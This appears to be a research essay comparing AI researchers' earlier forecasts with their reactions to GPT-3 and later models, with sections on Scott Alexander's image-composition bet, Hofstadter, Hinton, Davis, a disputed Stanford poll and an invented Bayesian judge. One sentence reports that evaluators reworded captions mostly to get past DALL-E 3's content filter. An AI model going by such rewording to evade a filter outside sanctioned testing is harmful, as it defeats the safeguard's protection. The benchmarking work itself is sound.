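| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and the bet's referee |

In September 2022 Alexander claimed victory after three months. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to check. Only the cat in a top hat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the llama, because some thought the object near its tail wasn't a bell. When raters tried to guess the captions from the images, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox. Alexander knew what each picture was meant to show, which probably made it easier for him to see it there, and he accepted that he hadn't won yet.

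Forecasters were also too optimistic about 2023. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90% for yes, but the answer was no. Even a precise criterion left some room for argument. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, credits Imagen 3 with four of the five captions, one more than Alexander did.

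GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI had released in March 2025, got all five right on the first attempt. Alexander had expected this to take a few months, but it took nearly three years. He was closer on the cause, because GPT-4o generates images with a large language model, though a much better one than "slightly better" suggests. Vitor's claim did worse, since hardly anyone considers GPT-4o a general intelligence. The captions had seemed to require understanding that only a complete mind would have, just as typefaces had to Hofstadter.

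### The five-legged dog

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agrees that Alexander won the bet but denies that image generators have mastered compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole out of its parts. He argues that the five captions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Within minutes he found new captions that GPT-4o got wrong. It failed in four consecutive attempts to draw a row of characters that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. He predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

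Training on the old captions can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which wasn't one of the five. But the failures Marcus reports are also real, and Alexander found that GPT-4o couldn't quite combine a lipsticked fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key in one picture.

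In the 2022 exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker had defended finding a new failure each time an old one disappears, which can look like moving the goalposts. He saw the blunders that Marcus and Davis collected from GPT-3 as experiments on whether people think the way the program does, and no single experiment settles a scientific question. This is a good defence if the question is how the programs work, but a weaker one if somebody has predicted that a particular failure will persist and it doesn't.

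Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, measured the change more systematically. They gave Conwell and Ullman's captions to DALL-E 3, after rewording 25 of the 75, mostly to get past its content filter. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", raters' average agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%. DALL-E 3 did noticeably worse on captions with reversed roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger, and on most captions that combined two relations.

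They suggest that DALL-E 3 struggles with scenes that were rare in its training data. To check this, they used a version of GPT-3 to estimate how probable each caption was, and found a correlation of only 0.09 with the raters' agreement, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The reversed captions are better evidence for their explanation than this correlation.

Programs that answer questions about pictures have a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues showed models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, photographs of people riding bicycles and of people doing other things with bicycles, then asked which group a new photograph belonged to. The models did worse than people on this kind of task. On a related test with abstract shapes, they did no better than chance with more than five objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues asked leading models to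 count things in doctored pictures, such as the legs of an animal or the stripes of a familiar logo after one had been added. The models were right about 17% of the time, because they usually gave the normal number. GPT-4o's difficulty with drawing a five-legged dog may have the same source.

BabyVision, a test published in January 2026, comes close to Moravec's comparison with a small child. Its 388 puzzles require very little language or knowledge, and include tracing a line through a tangle and spotting which shape differs. Adults averaged 94%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored just under 50%, below the six-year-olds in the comparison, even though such models could by then pass professional exams. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the score may be out of date.

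## Comparing what researchers said before with what they said after

Comparing what a 1980s AI researcher said on a known date with what the same person later said about GPT-3 or its successors can show how they reacted to the new systems, which test scores can't. The ability itself may have surprised them, or the way engineers achieved it, or the date. For example, someone who expected hand-written rules to produce essays by 2100 would not be surprised by the essays, but would be astonished by the method and the early date.

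No early document survives for several people, so this report treats their accounts only as retrospective. People can also fail to predict something without finding it shocking, as with emoji, which few people predicted in 1990 but nobody would have called impossible.

### Davis's order of surprises

The biggest surprise of Davis's career was Infoseek, a search engine that a fellow researcher, David McAllester, showed him in 1995. He was amazed that searching the web was even feasible. His second biggest surprise was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. In 2010 he would have bet at long odds that nobody could do this for another ten years. His list also includes the 2019 result on the Winograd Schema Challenge and the success of corpus-based learning, which he did not anticipate at all and still finds "extremely counterintuitive".

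This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the accomplishments "as such" would not have surprised him so much. Watson and the Winograd result are both accomplishments in language, and both are less impressive than GPT-3's. In December 2023, when Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI, Davis replied that he had not foreseen it in 2010, 2016 or 2019.

The statements fit together better if the Davis of 1980 was more optimistic than the Davis of 2010. Ignoring overlap, the chance he gave to fluent machine prose by 2022 was

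$$P(\text{fluent prose}) = P(\text{through written-in knowledge}) + P(\text{through training on text})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1980 he would have said 50% for the first term and 2% for the second. A fluent program would then hardly have surprised him, but how it worked would have. Thirty years later, after written-in knowledge had produced little, he might have said 5% for each, and both the program's fluency and how it worked would have surprised him.

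There is some support for this reading. Davis remembers the hopes of forty and fifty years ago as much larger than what followed. William Benzon, who worked on computer models of meaning in the 1970s, has a similar memory. He recalls in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) that he once thought a program would read a Shakespeare play in an interesting way within twenty years. He meant that researchers could inspect the program, trace what it had done and learn what happens in a human reader. He never published this forecast, and he says the collapse of AI funding in the 1980s ended the dream. Lenat did publish a similarly optimistic forecast, that a system would have human breadth of knowledge in about two decades.

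The Winograd episode also partly fits. Davis thought that machines could beat the challenge using knowledge that people had written into them, but he doesn't say when he expected this to happen. His 1990 textbook, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*, explains how to express such knowledge in logic, so it shows where he put his effort but isn't a forecast. His central claim, about what would have surprised him in 1980 or 1990, therefore remains a retrospective report. The method clearly surprised him, and so did the timing of at least two results. He and his friends disagree about whether the abilities would have surprised him, and the answer still rests on their word.

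Davis doesn't see the lack of surprise as a reason to dismiss the programs. He ends his note by saying current trends may lead to human-level AI without producing any significant insight into language, science or human thought.

### Hofstadter, from chess to ChatGPT

Hofstadter left a much longer record. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he speculated that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry rather than play. He also expected computers to write beautiful music, but not soon, and only after programs had emotions as complex as ours.

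Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's first speculation in 1997. A reader of Marcus's newsletter points out that Hofstadter could have used his own prediction to argue that searching through moves *is* general intelligence. Instead of concluding that Deep Blue was intelligent, he stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence, with good reason, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

The speculation about music looked doubtful by 2000. That April, Hofstadter ran a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" According to an attendee's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), he told the audience that the composer David Cope had written a program whose pieces listeners took for human work. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) gives his real question for the day as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", where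 '93 could mean 2093, 2493 or any other year that rhymed.

Hofstadter has since said that he used to expect a longer wait than that. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast posted in June 2023, Amy Jo Kim asked him what frightened him about AI. He answered that when he started out the goal had seemed "infinitely far away", and that he had expected hundreds of years to pass before anything came even remotely near a human mind. The question he posed in 2000 allows for hundreds of years, but also for less than one century. He may have meant 2093 as a joke, or he may now remember his younger self as a little more confident than he was, and the surviving notes don't show which.

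Hofstadter's statements about translation offer the clearest comparison. In January 2018 he wrote in *The Atlantic* about the shallowness of Google Translate. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't one day translate admirably, but he believed that day was extremely far off and admitted he hoped it was. Four years later he wrote in *The Economist* that networks "translate complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second". In the same article he put machine consciousness at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to it and said his record of prediction wasn't impressive. A year later he told Kim that humans might be eclipsed "soon", and that part of him thought this meant five years and part of him thought twenty.

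His change of mind was less sudden than these public statements suggest. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* says he had been voicing such worries in private since at least 2014. His former student Melanie Mitchell described them in print before GPT-3, opening a 2019 book with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told a room of engineers that he was terrified. He feared that simple methods would be enough to imitate what he most admired in people. His published articles alone would have given a misleading idea of what he expected, and the same could be true of other researchers whose conversations were not recorded.

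In the interview Hofstadter also applied a standard from his own book to the new programs. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences. He decided that its words meant nothing because they didn't track anything in the world, and he argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that symbols acquire meaning when they reliably do. ChatGPT still made absurd mistakes, such as "proving" that every number of the form $3n+1$ is odd, although $n=1$ gives 4. But most of what it wrote was coherent, so he felt he had to grant it some meaning, and from there some ideas, thinking and degree of consciousness. This is the reverse of the AI effect, since he kept his standard and changed his verdict because the programs performed better.

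The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes a passage from that same summer in which he called it a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world. This doesn't contradict his fear, since one can fear what a system may become and still distrust its present answers. But his emphasis varied enough that a journalist could present him as a convert or a sceptic by choosing which statement to quote.

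Hofstadter was surprised by one-directional networks because he believed that deep thinking needs loops. Commenters on the LessWrong post replied that there is a loop of a kind. The network adds each new fragment of text to its own input, so by the hundredth fragment it has worked through its earlier output many times. This only partly resolves his puzzle, since each step adds nothing to the input except the fragment the network has just chosen.

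### The people who built networks

Researchers who had spent the 1980s on neural networks had most to gain from saying that they knew all along. Several say the opposite.

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton helped make backpropagation well known and described a small network he had trained on about 100 facts about two invented families. He now presents that network as an ancestor of today's language models, but the paper didn't forecast anything like GPT-3. The useful early record of his expectations is from 2015, when *The New Yorker* reported that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. The two statements agree fairly well, so in this case a researcher's memory of his forecast matches the published report. Days later he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

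Hinton's reason for changing his mind had to do with learning more than with any single feat. Fortune (2023) reports his comparison of a brain with about 100 trillion connections and a language model with between 500 billion and a trillion. GPT-4, he said, nevertheless knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Taken literally, that is at least

$$\frac{100 \text{ trillion}}{1 \text{ trillion}} \times 100 = 10{,}000$$

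times as much knowledge per connection, and he suggested that the machine might have the better learning algorithm. The sum is very rough. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, nobody has a unit for knowledge, and most of a brain's connections have jobs other than storing facts. But it does show which belief gave way. Hinton had long assumed that making networks more like the brain would make them better.

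At least one of Hinton's predictions before 2023 was too optimistic. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because networks would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and need more of them. He later concluded that his forecasts for general intelligence had erred in the other direction, placing it much too far in the future.

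Terrence Sejnowski, who in the 1980s trained a network to read English text aloud, wrote in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022) that something was happening that "was not expected even a few years ago". He also suggested that general intelligence seemed to be emerging, though not in the way the field's pioneers envisioned. By his own account, both the timing and the method surprised him. No early forecast of his is available for comparison.

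Sejnowski also disputed Hofstadter's evidence. He told GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, then asked again about walking across the English Channel and carrying the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt, and it replied "Nonsense" to both. He concluded that Hofstadter had learned more about his own prompts than about the program. That conclusion is too generous to GPT-3, because when Sejnowski also told it to explain its answers, it called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense on the grounds that ants vary in size. Sejnowski thought answers like this would sound reasoned coming from a person, but a person would have said a few millimetres.

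Yoshua Bengio, whose group built one of the first neural language models around 2000, was better placed than almost anyone to foresee GPT-3. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others, and he described its "unexpected and rapid rise" to WNYC Studios. These are also retrospective reports, but forecasts that other people made in advance make them believable. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* describes a 2021 contest in which skilled forecasters predicted how well the best program would do a year later on two hard exams.

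| Exam | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| School mathematics competitions | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The professor who ran the contest had expected even slower progress in mathematics than the forecasters did. The size of that miss was partly luck, because Google's researchers published the 50% result one day before the deadline, and until then the best published score was about 7%.

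Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him, because language had seemed different. Yet he thinks language models are a poor route to intelligence, since they imitate what people write and have no goal in the world that would show whether they are right. This objection rests on a standard he set out in a short essay of November 2001, nearly twenty years before GPT-3, where he argued that an AI system can maintain its knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge for itself.

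### People whose opinion hardly moved

Lenat had dismissed the idea of a big enough neural net in 1987. In the summer of 2023, weeks before his death, he and Marcus published a paper on what language models might learn from Cyc. They called the models' abilities "often uncanny" but said the models produce plausible answers without assuring correct ones. They listed 16 things a trustworthy AI should be able to do, and offered explicit knowledge and reasoning as the remedy. This is almost the 1987 position, with the large difference that hand-written knowledge no longer has to come first and can be added to models already trained on text. The paper reads as a practical offer of help and doesn't dwell on the earlier mistake.

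Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that engineers should begin with insect-like robots. He noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that move and perceive than to get from there to language, and inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can act in the world. In 2017, he estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* that machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people were well over 100 years off. In May 2023, he told the same magazine that GPT-4 had no connection to the world, only correlations between words, and that it was good at saying what an answer should sound like.

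Brooks's complaint follows from what he wrote in 1991. But his 1991 argument would have led readers to expect capable robots before fluent language, and fluent language came first. His long estimate covers consciousness as well as intelligence, and GPT-4's successes don't refute it.

The available forecast from Yann LeCun, who built the digit-reading network at Bell Labs, dates only from January 2022. He said on a podcast that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering that question correctly within about a year. Their answers are weaker evidence because his example had been on the internet in the meantime, but "never" was still a bad forecast. He has continued to argue that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence, a broader claim that the table example doesn't settle.

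### Pinker, and some younger researchers

Pinker isn't an AI researcher, but he argued with the researchers building neural networks at the time. In 1988 he and Alan Prince published a long critique of a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. In *The Language Instinct* (1994) he forecast that machines would threaten stock analysts well before gardeners and cooks, whose jobs he thought were safe for decades. That forecast looks good. In 2022 he admitted on Aaronson's blog that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about engineering, but he denied that it was a model of how people use language. The 1988 critique had made the same psychological argument about the past-tense network.

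In the same essay, Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show off the imitation. That year, Sejnowski reported that journalists, advertising writers and programmers were already using such models for first drafts. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief in which ChatGPT had invented the precedents. Pinker was wrong about what people would do with the program, but the invented precedents lend some support to his low opinion of it.

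Aaronson's later account can be checked against a recording of his 2009 remark about thousands of years. In a 2022 comment that New Savanna reprints, he remembers hearing that human-level AI would appear once computers matched the brain's speed, and thinking it one of the "stupidest theses" he had ever heard. He thought somebody would also have to work out what to do with all that computing power, which might take centuries or millennia. This memory also agrees with the record. He now says that the thesis contained more truth than almost anyone imagined in 2000. Both the date and the method surprised him, because he had expected that researchers would need a theory first.

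Mikhail Belkin, who works on the mathematics of machine learning, gave the most specific explanation of why he didn't foresee this progress. In reply to Aaronson's question, he wrote that around 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it implied such progress should be impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future. He wrote that a radically new method might have taken 100 years or 1,000.

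On 14 March 1995, two Bell Labs researchers, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, signed two bets about this gap between theory and practice, with dinners as the stakes and LeCun as witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why big neural nets trained on large databases work as well as they do. Vapnik, a founder of modern learning theory, bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still be using nets essentially like those of 1995. Both lost. Banks were still reading cheques with such networks in 2005, and Belkin's comment suggests that the theory was still misleading people five years later. Neither bet was about fluent prose, but many of their colleagues were also wrong about whether the networks would last and whether theory would explain them.

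Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook since 1995, replied to Aaronson that Kurzweil's forecasts seem to him to rest on little more than drawing exponential curves, yet have turned out better than Norvig's own. Over time, he has increasingly leaned towards Kurzweil. He says he put this conflict on record a decade earlier. He doesn't say which of his own forecasts failed.

### The Stanford poll

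Kurzweil's story about a Stanford poll would be useful evidence of what AI experts expected around 2000 if it were accurate, but two versions of it differ. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he says that after he predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, Stanford held a conference on the claim and polled experts. The consensus was that it would take hundreds of years, if it ever happened, and 25% said it never would. A later version, on LifeArchitect.ai's page *Ray Kurzweil*, puts the conference in 2000, with several hundred AI experts. About 80% of them agreed that it would happen but thought it would take a hundred years, and Kurzweil was the lone exception.

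The shares of doubters, 25% and 20%, are close enough. "A hundred years" and "hundreds of years" are not.

The conference must be Hofstadter's symposium of 1 April 2000, whose title plays on Kurzweil's book. Three days beforehand, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart forwarded an announcement, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), that names Hofstadter as organiser, so Stanford itself had not set out to examine Kurzweil's date. The attendee's report on the Ceptual Institute's site, dated 5 April, describes nine speakers and an overflow crowd of 700 to 800. It mentions no poll, and neither do the other attendee's notes, which go through the speakers one by one. Both writers could have missed a show of hands, but even if there was one, anyone could attend, so it would have measured the views of enthusiasts and curious people from Silicon Valley.

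Kurzweil was apparently not the only speaker who expected intelligent machines within decades rather than centuries. Hofstadter had deliberately left out anyone who believed that intelligence needs a biological brain, as Mike Linksvayer (2000) noted on a mailing list that week. In the transcript of his talk in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec says Kurzweil has covered nearly everything he himself had planned to say. He expects his own robots to take thirty or forty years to develop, and calls this about the time scale "the speakers have all been talking about". That overstates the agreement, because John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computing, told the audience that software was improving far more slowly than hardware.

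Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports on a conference at Carnegie Mellon University around the same time, where most of the panel expected computers to match or surpass human reasoning within 50 years. The organisers had asked about the year 2050, which may have suggested the 50-year figure.

Kurzweil may have merged two events, though this is a guess. In the *Worth* interview he moves directly from Stanford to a conference in 2006, and the pessimistic poll at that year's AI@50 meeting resembles his story more than anything on record from 2000. He also has a reason to remember the experts as hostile, since their doubts make his predicted date look bolder. Until somebody finds a record of the vote, the story shouldn't count as evidence of what AI researchers believed around 2000.

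### The pairs side by side

| Person | Earlier record | Later reaction | What surprised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | No forecast from 1980 or 1990 | 2022, 2023 | The method, and the timing of some results; he says the abilities would not have |
| Hofstadter | 1979, 2000, 2018 | 2022, 2023 | Ability, method and date |
| Hinton | 2015 | 2023 | The date, and how much a network can learn |
| Sejnowski | None found | 2022 | The date and the method |
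| Bengio | None found | 2023 | How large and fast the advance was |
| Sutton | 2001 | 2025 | That networks handle language so well |
| Lenat | 1987 | 2023 | Little, by his account |
| Brooks | 1991, 2017 | 2023 | Little, by his account |
| LeCun | 2022 | Since 2023 | Little, by his account |
| Pinker | 1988, 1994 | 2022 | What a very large network can do |
| Aaronson | 2009 | 2022, 2023 | The date and the method |

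Only Hofstadter, Lenat, Brooks and Pinker have a document from the 1980s or 1990s, or just before, that is relevant to language or thought. Three of the four had proposed a theory of what intelligence or language requires, which gave them something to defend. Most researchers had no theory to defend, and they left neither a forecast nor a reaction.

Many of the people whose reactions would be most informative died before GPT-3 was released: McCarthy in 2011, Waltz in 2012, Minsky in 2016 and Dreyfus in 2017. Each left written views that could have been compared with a reaction, and their admirers now disagree about what they would have said.

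Public statements from surviving researchers are also an unrepresentative sample. Newspapers give space to a famous sceptic who says he is terrified, but not to a retired engineer who says AI developed about as expected. Aaronson's question drew 275 replies, but they came from readers of a blog that already discussed AI regularly, and from people willing to admit in public that they had been wrong. A fairer test would put the same questions to every surviving person on an AI society's 1985 membership list.

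## Would they have judged these systems near human level?

Davis and his friends disagree about how someone in 1980 or 1990 would have judged GPT-3 after trying it. Nobody can run that experiment, and neither side has fully described it. The result would depend on who the person was, what they saw, what they learned about the program and how the question was worded.

### Setting up the experiment

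If someone had demonstrated GPT-3 on a terminal in an AI laboratory in 1985, they would have had to make at least five choices about how to run the demonstration. Each would probably have affected how close to human level the researchers judged the system to be.

| Choice | Favours "near human level" | Favours "a long way to go" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Believes that fluent language requires general understanding | Has built language programs and knows how people choose examples for a demonstration |
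| Access | Ten of the best outputs | An afternoon at the keyboard |
| Failures | Left out | Shown with the successes |
| Method | Kept secret | Explained: the program predicts the next fragment of text |
| Question | "Is this impressive?" | "How many years until machines match people?" |

Almost any judge would have called GPT-3 impressive, and Davis agrees. Whether judges would have called it intelligent depends on what they meant by the word. The friends' claim is about how far AI still had to go to match people, and a judge could find GPT-3 astonishing, call it intelligent in some sense and still expect that to take another fifty years.

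The verdict would also depend on when the judge was told the program was written. A judge told that a colleague wrote it last month would conclude that progress is extremely fast, while one told that it comes from 2020 might be disappointed that it took 35 years. Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan had a program reading its way to the frontier of human knowledge by about 2005 and then making discoveries. Anyone who believed them in 1987 would have thought a 2020 program was well behind schedule if it gave a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt.

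People still make the friends' claim about other years. In Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a writer with over 40 years in technology imagines taking the coding programs of early 2026 back to November 2022. The writer claims that everyone who saw them, including researchers with decades of experience in machine learning, would have said "this is intelligent". "Everyone" is almost certainly too strong, since Marcus published his criteria for general intelligence in 2022 and still denied in 2026 that any system had met the standard.

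### The belief that language needs everything else

Views from the period support the friends' inference. Many researchers thought that a machine could not handle open-ended language without understanding the world in general, so they would have taken fluent prose to imply that broader understanding.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an early argument for this in 1960, and researchers were still citing it decades later. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that toy boxes fit inside playpens but not writing pens. Since a text can depend on any fact, he concluded that high-quality translation would require a machine with encyclopedic knowledge and the ability to reason with it. He thought this was a reason to give up on high-quality machine translation. Winograd started from a similar premise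 around 1970, that a computer can't deal reasonably with language unless it understands the subject.

By the late 1980s the belief had entered researchers' slang. Erik Mueller used the term "AI-complete" in a 1987 dissertation, and the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' expressions, applies it to problems that would require human-level intelligence to solve. Its two examples are human-level vision and a human-level ability to understand and speak a natural language. Because the term was slang, the entry is better evidence of what people in laboratories took for granted than a philosopher's book, which may give only the philosopher's opinion.

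GPT-3 fell far short of the standard "as well as a human." Writers of the period seldom said whether they meant text that reads well or full command of its subject, because they had little reason to expect a system to write well without that command. The claim that they would have judged GPT-3 near human level holds only for researchers who would have taken good writing as proof that the system had full command of the subject.

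When GPT-3 appeared, *gpt 3 etc* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, drew nearly that inference. It suggests that a rough test for general intelligence is to pass Turing's test and solve general problems, and that GPT-3 seems to do preliminary versions of both in its recorded conversations. The evidence was transcripts that users had chosen to share, as in the friends' version of the experiment.

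Within weeks, Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, drew the opposite conclusion in *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (2020). It is a satirical list of breakthroughs, each with a short speech about how nobody could do such a thing without being intelligent. The list begins with the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The entry for GPT-3 repeats the one for its predecessor, GPT-2, word for word. Togelius concludes that GPT-3 removes the misconception "that you need to be generally intelligent to produce surface-level coherent text".

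This refutes the belief only if GPT-3 lacks general intelligence. Togelius argues that it does because he thinks there is probably no such thing as general intelligence, even in people, and not because of the mistakes GPT-3 makes. No program could therefore have persuaded him that it had any. A judge in 1985 who was sure that fluency required general understanding could have concluded from the same facts that GPT-3 understood. The judge would need other evidence about the program to choose between the two conclusions.

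Some people at the time had already rejected the inference on principle. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 describes a man who follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It would converse perfectly but have no intelligence of its own. Many AI researchers rejected Searle's argument, so it doesn't represent the field's view, but someone in a laboratory in 1985 might well have known it.

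### An afternoon at the keyboard

Davis's case depends on letting the judge see the failures. The programmer Kevin Lacker got GPT-3 to say that his foot had two eyes. In July 2020 it also offered him a joke, asking what fish say when they step on broken glass. He guessed "Ouch?" and it replied, "No, fish do not have ears." This exchange appears in Mind Matters (2020), a site run by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design and has an interest in making machines look unintelligent. The transcript is still a fair example of what a curious person could encounter without trying to trick the system.

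How soon a judge would meet something like this depends on how long they keep asking. Suppose (the figure is invented) that 5% of ordinary questions produce an answer no sane adult would give. The chance of seeing at least one in $n$ questions is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 64% after 20 questions and 95% after 60. A judge with an afternoon to spare would almost certainly find one.

Experienced researchers would also have known to type their own questions before they believed a transcript. Drew McDermott, who later warned of an "AI Winter", complained in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" that colleagues gave their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed that the programs did what the names implied. He suggested calling such a routine G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

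Researchers in 1985 were used to expert systems giving ridiculous answers outside their specialties, and the remedy was to add more knowledge. They might have seen GPT-3's mistakes as gaps that somebody would soon fill. Davis assumes that his colleagues would have taken the mistakes as signs of a fundamental problem, which is plausible for mistakes as strange as the fish joke but isn't certain.

### A judge who changes her mind twice

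The two arguments can be combined in one calculation. All its numbers are invented.

A judge in 1985 thinks there is a 10% chance that the program on the terminal is generally intelligent. If it is, she gives it a 90% chance of writing fluently on any subject. If it isn't, she gives it only a 0.1% chance. She updates her odds by the rule

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{general intelligence})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no general intelligence})}$$

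Her odds start at 1 to 9. After she reads some fluent text they are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.001} = 100,$$

or 99%. She is now the person the friends had in mind.

Then she asks her own questions and gets answers like the one about the fish. She thinks a generally intelligent program would have a 1% chance of making such mistakes and any other fluent program an 80% chance, so her odds that this one is generally intelligent fall to $100 \times 0.01/0.8 = 1.25$, or a probability of 56%. She is still unsure because she had thought it nearly impossible for a program without general intelligence to be this fluent, or for one with it to make these mistakes.

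An explanation of the method might break the tie. If she learns that the program was trained on half a trillion words of text, she may raise her estimate of the chance that a program without general intelligence would become fluent that way from 0.1% to 5%.

| What the judge knows | Odds | Probability of general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| It writes fluently | 100 to 1 | 99% |
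| It writes fluently, and how engineers built it | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| It writes fluently and makes strange mistakes | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| All of this | 1 to 40 | 2% |

With these numbers, the same judge agrees with the friends after a selective demonstration and with Davis after a full one. Neither disclosure alone brings her estimate below 50%.

The method could also have pushed her the other way. Hinton thought that a network that stored so much knowledge in so few connections might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Many linguists in 1985 believed that counting words could never produce grammar, let alone essays, and they might have rejected the explanation and suspected that a person was writing the output. The 5% is therefore the least certain figure in the example, and without it she is still undecided.

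### ELIZA, SHRDLU and Deep Blue

Researchers of the time did get to judge several machines that looked startlingly capable, and some of their reactions survive.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs might treat patients. AI researchers knew how it worked and were much less impressed. Weizenbaum had predicted this in his 1966 paper, where he wrote that a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains its workings plainly enough.

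Researchers took Winograd's blocks program, SHRDLU, far more seriously. It kept track of what "it" and "the one" referred to, carried out requests and explained why it had moved a block. At MIT, Minsky and Papert hoped to build up from such miniature worlds towards ordinary knowledge. They failed, and Winograd himself had abandoned the approach by the time he wrote his 1986 book with Flores. In a 1991 oral history he said that he had worked through the famous published dialogue line by line and had never tried to make the program ready for strangers to use, so the program owed much of its reputation to a prepared demonstration.

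SHRDLU offers the friends some support, because it shows that experts can overestimate a program from a well-chosen transcript, even when they have the code. But those experts overestimated how far the method would extend. They didn't conclude that SHRDLU itself was close to human level. Hofstadter reprinted an adapted version of its dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* without suggesting that human-level machines were near.

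When Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." After it won a match against him in May 1997, McCarthy complained in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He had wanted chess to reveal how people think, but Deep Blue played by examining about 200 million positions a second. McDermott, more generous, wrote in *The New York Times* that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings, though he claimed only that it had a little intelligence about one thing.

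These reactions support Davis, since researchers lowered their opinion of each machine after looking at how it worked. But ELIZA, SHRDLU and Deep Blue were all narrow, and their methods explained their limits. Someone who has read ELIZA's rules can predict which sentences it will mishandle, but knowing that GPT-3 predicts the next fragment of text isn't enough to predict whether it will answer a question about fish correctly. A judge in 1985 could not have dismissed GPT-3 as quickly as Hofstadter dismissed chess.

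### Has it already happened?

Researchers who have had unlimited access to modern systems still disagree about whether those systems are near human level. They usually argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several definitions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) describes it as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and notes that some experts saw only "sparks" of AGI in that year's models while others thought it had already arrived.

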